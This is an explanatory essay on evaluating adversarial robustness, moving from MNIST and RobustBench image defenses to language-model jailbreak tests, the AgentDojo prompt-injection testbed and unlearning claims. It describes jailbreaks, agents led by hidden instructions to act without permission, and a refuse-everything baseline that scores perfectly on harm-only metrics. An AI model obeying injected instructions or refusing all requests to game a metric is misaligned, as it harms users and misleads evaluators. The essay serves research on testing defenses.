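The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a long checklist for evaluating defenses, but it does not cover which image data set to use. The closest item is a suggestion to try the defense on data other than images. Audio is the easiest comparison because a recording, like a picture, is a long list of mostly continuous numbers. Text is discrete, so defenses are often harder to apply to it.

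The guide also advises matching the distance measure to the data. It suggests that ℓ0 changes may deserve more attention than ℓ∞ changes when features take only two values. MNIST is nearly binary, and the Madry network, though very robust to ℓ∞ changes, typically failed after four pixels were altered.

Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the checklist as proof that a defense works. Some useless defenses probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not. Carlini and colleagues also estimate that only one paper re-evaluates old defenses for every ten that propose new ones. A single re-evaluation can cover a dozen defenses, but many published figures must still rest on the inventors' own tests.

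Those tests soon seemed to improve. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defenses from recent machine-learning conferences and broke every one. The inventors had often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one.

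The six recurring lessons that Tramèr and colleagues drew all concern the attack rather than the data set, such as choosing a loss that tracks success or aiming at the one component that matters. By 2020, then, reliance on MNIST was no longer the main problem with evaluations. The tools for breaking these defenses already existed, and a harder data set would not have made the inventors of the defenses use them well.

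### Birds and bicycles

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation budget. An attacker could submit any image, as long as people agreed on what it showed, and the defender's model had to say "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that attackers could photograph real birds, render them in 3D or generate them with another model.

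Without a perturbation budget, an attack might change an image's true label, so at least three people would judge each submission. An image would count only if all of them were certain that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. A single confident error on such an image would break a defense. To stop a model from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images. The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

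Brown and colleagues chose their task because people can label any image reliably, ordinary machine learning is almost perfect on unaltered images, and a hand-coded program could not solve it. MNIST nearly fails the last criterion because a hand-coded rounding step provides most of the robustness.

A warm-up with three fixed attacks preceded the contest. One tried every rotation and shift on a grid. SPSA, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs, made ℓ∞ changes, and the Boundary Attack made ℓ2 changes. The warm-up had two tasks, a two-class version of MNIST and the bird-or-bicycle photographs. For both, the project's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists each model's accuracy when it may abstain on a fifth of the images.

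| Task and model | Clean | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary network | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, PGD-trained network | 100% | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Photographs, ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Photographs, best entry of January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Photographs, entry of December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

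MNIST was the harder test for the rotation attack, which fooled both digit networks every time but rarely fooled an undefended photograph network. The photograph network had trained on far more varied images, with objects at many angles and positions, whereas MNIST's makers centred every digit. The settings may also have differed between the tasks.

Brown and colleagues expected that some defenses would beat the fixed attacks without making a model more robust, and they built one to demonstrate this. It adds random noise to the image and reports every class score as exactly 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary that the Boundary Attack tries to follow, and the rounded scores leave SPSA with no gradient to estimate. They report that this stopped both attacks completely. The defense does not help against rotations, because the grid search tries every setting regardless.

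The organizers planned to open the full contest once someone had conclusively beaten the warm-up. In April 2020, they were still checking the December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato. The full contest seems never to have opened. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded in July 2024 that the code had last changed in September 2020. A testbed with careful rules is of little use if they are too hard to carry out, and this one needed prize money, a review board and several people to judge every image.

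### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (2020), a narrower testbed that is easier to run, lasted longer. Its public leaderboard runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model and also accepts outside results from adaptive attacks. It also collects models that resist common image corruptions. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's four adversarial leaderboards, none of which uses MNIST.

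| Data set and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench had 75.22% and 42.66%, so robust accuracy was 31 points lower with ten times as many classes and the same image size and budget. The ImageNet average was measured at half that budget, so it looks better next to these figures than it would at 8/255.

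The model in second place on CIFAR-10 shows why a standard attack is not enough. MeanSparse adds an extra operation to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues after training. Bunzel calls it the most robust model because it kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than the network it was built on. A gradient attack that approximates the added operation, in the way Athalye and colleagues proposed for rounding, lowered the figure to 73.10%, which eliminated the improvement over the original network.

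RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for it. Its documentation describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and adaptive evaluations as very time-consuming. Listing both figures is a reasonable compromise, given Tramèr and colleagues' finding that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, but it works only for models that someone has attacked by hand.

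Robust models lose much more accuracy on clean photographs than on clean MNIST digits. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These gaps are approximate because the ordinary accuracies come from other projects with their own training recipes, and only ten CIFAR-100 models had an exact match. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost 0.4 points, so someone who worked only on digits would conclude that adversarial training barely reduces accuracy on clean images.

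### First hurdle or false lead?

One argument for keeping MNIST is that experiments on it need little computation. A researcher can train a network on digits in minutes or hours, run far more attacks on it than on a photograph classifier, and check small networks exactly. Schott and colleagues added that the field had not solved even this data set, and it seems sensible to fix the easy problem first. On this view, MNIST is useful for ruling out defenses, because one that fails there is unlikely to work on photographs, but a defense that succeeds still needs a harder test.

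Critics reply that researchers rarely interpret success on MNIST so modestly. Several published papers on detection methods reported results only on MNIST. Pixel rounding perhaps took more research effort to follow up than these methods did, because it works on digits and explaining its failure on photographs required a separate study.

The disagreement depends on whether failure on MNIST predicts failure elsewhere, and the evidence is mixed. In relative terms, the dropout detector protected CIFAR-10 better than MNIST. Training against several distances at once collapsed on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and the warm-up's rotations mainly fooled the digit networks. In each case, a researcher who used MNIST as a filter would have been too pessimistic.

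A failure on MNIST is worth acting on when the researcher can explain what caused it and the cause also exists in photographs. If a gradient attack breaks a detector because the detector ignores most of the image, the attack will probably work on CIFAR-10 too. A success needs the same kind of explanation, and without one the result is mainly useful for finding bugs in the code.

### Four checks, with examples from current testbeds

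The same questions arise for language models, whose safety tests are newer and less settled. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how several of these tests go wrong, with examples that fit the lessons from MNIST.

Researchers should first run the simplest baseline that exploits a testbed's quirks. On MNIST, that baseline rounds each pixel to black or white. Many tests of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defender can filter the model's answers with something that resembles the judge, and that filter may score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. If a proposed defense scores no better than such a filter, the test has not shown that the defense does anything more. An even simpler baseline refuses every request, and it gets a perfect score on any test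 that counts only harmful answers.

A tester should also confirm that the allowed changes to an input do not change its correct answer. At a budget of 0.4, many MNIST answers counted as robust were wrong because the changes had altered which digit the image showed. Many jailbreak tests instead make the model look weaker than it is, because they count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Reading a sample of the answers would catch this, though it is harder than reading digits because, as Rando and colleagues point out, people without expertise struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work.

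Testing on a second data set helps only if it differs from the first in the property that might explain the result. Evaluations overestimated MeanSparse's robustness by about two points on CIFAR-10 and two and a half points on CIFAR-100. Both sets contain small colour photographs, so testing on the second repeated the error.

Testbeds for language-model agents have the same problem. AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. It can measure an attack's success precisely, since the attacker wants a concrete action, such as sending an email without permission. But its environment is simulated, and new tasks take a lot of work to add. A defense that does well on AgentDojo might be fitted to its particular kind of task. Testing the defense with different tools and documents might reveal this, but testing it on more AgentDojo tasks would not.

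The last check is to write down what success would imply elsewhere before running the second test. A researcher who writes "This network resists changes of 0.3 on images whose pixels are nearly all black or white" can predict trouble on CIFAR-10, while "This network is robust" is too vague to support that prediction. Developers who try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge also need to word their claims carefully. Rando and colleagues cite studies in which a model could no longer produce some information although its weights may still have contained it. A good score on an unlearning test supports the claim that the model does not answer those questions when asked in that way. It does not show that the knowledge is gone, and an attacker who can retrain the model may be able to recover it.

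### What the image defenses suggest about language models

Rando and colleagues first called their paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, then retitled the 2026 conference version *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking image defenses. The four argue that a decade of work has not solved even the easily defined problem of small pixel changes, and that the field has now moved to problems that are worse in three ways.

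Language-model problems are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and nobody has found a natural limit on what an attacker may type. They are harder to solve because text is discrete and the possible inputs are practically endless, so the gradient methods that worked on images work poorly. They are also harder to evaluate. The judge may be wrong or open to attack, and companies often change their models without announcing it, whereas everyone who entered the MNIST challenge attacked the same fixed network.

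One of the four objections the paper considers is that the field naturally looks harder now that it has finally turned from toy problems to real ones. The paper leaves this largely unanswered, and it is a fair point, because a jailbreak matters to a company in a way that a misread digit does not.

Another argument is that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than classifying images, because an image classifier has to give different answers to different pictures, while a safe model only has to avoid producing certain content. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to define what the model must never produce or to check that it doesn't. They also compare methods that look for warning signs inside a language model to detectors for adversarial images, which newer attacks eventually defeated.

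A third objection is that layered filters and some secrecy may reduce the risk enough. They accept that such systems protect users, but say that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing them properly. The last objection is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. They grant that this may be true on average, but say the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful content under a determined attack.

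That last reply is partly persuasive, but the experience with images supports it less directly than claimed, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.8% in the original work of Mądry and colleagues to 73.71%. Progress was slow and took a lot of compute, on a problem with fixed rules and strong attacks.

### Where the comparison is weak

MNIST's main quirk was in its pixel values, and anyone could have found it by counting them. The known quirks of language-model tests are mostly in the scoring, so finding them requires examining the judge rather than counting words in the test prompts.

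Attack strength also differs between images and language models. On images, automated attacks beat people at finding the worst case, and very different attacks on the MNIST challenge network reduced its accuracy to nearly the same level. Skilled people still outdo automated methods on language models, according to Rando and colleagues. A low measured attack success rate on a language model is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than 88.00% accuracy under attack was for the MNIST challenge network.

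Some attackers of language models can retrain the model as well as choose its input. Allowing retraining makes sense if the attacker's aim is to extract dangerous knowledge from a model whose weights are public. It would have been pointless on MNIST, because the attacker could simply teach the network to misread digits. Research on attacks against image classifiers does not show how to defend against an attacker who can retrain the model.

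For research that aims at understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, similar to small pixel changes. One example is to allow an attacker only a fixed number of extra words at the start of a request. The MNIST results suggest that such problems should also be checked for trivial solutions. The budget of 0.3 on digits was as well defined as 8/255 on photographs, yet a rounding step provided most of the robustness. Similarly, a defender who knew how many words the attacker could add might delete that many from the start of every request. Most long requests would still make sense without those words, but the deletion would not protect against an attacker who added words anywhere else. Anyone who sets up such a problem should first try this deletion and see how much of the problem remains.
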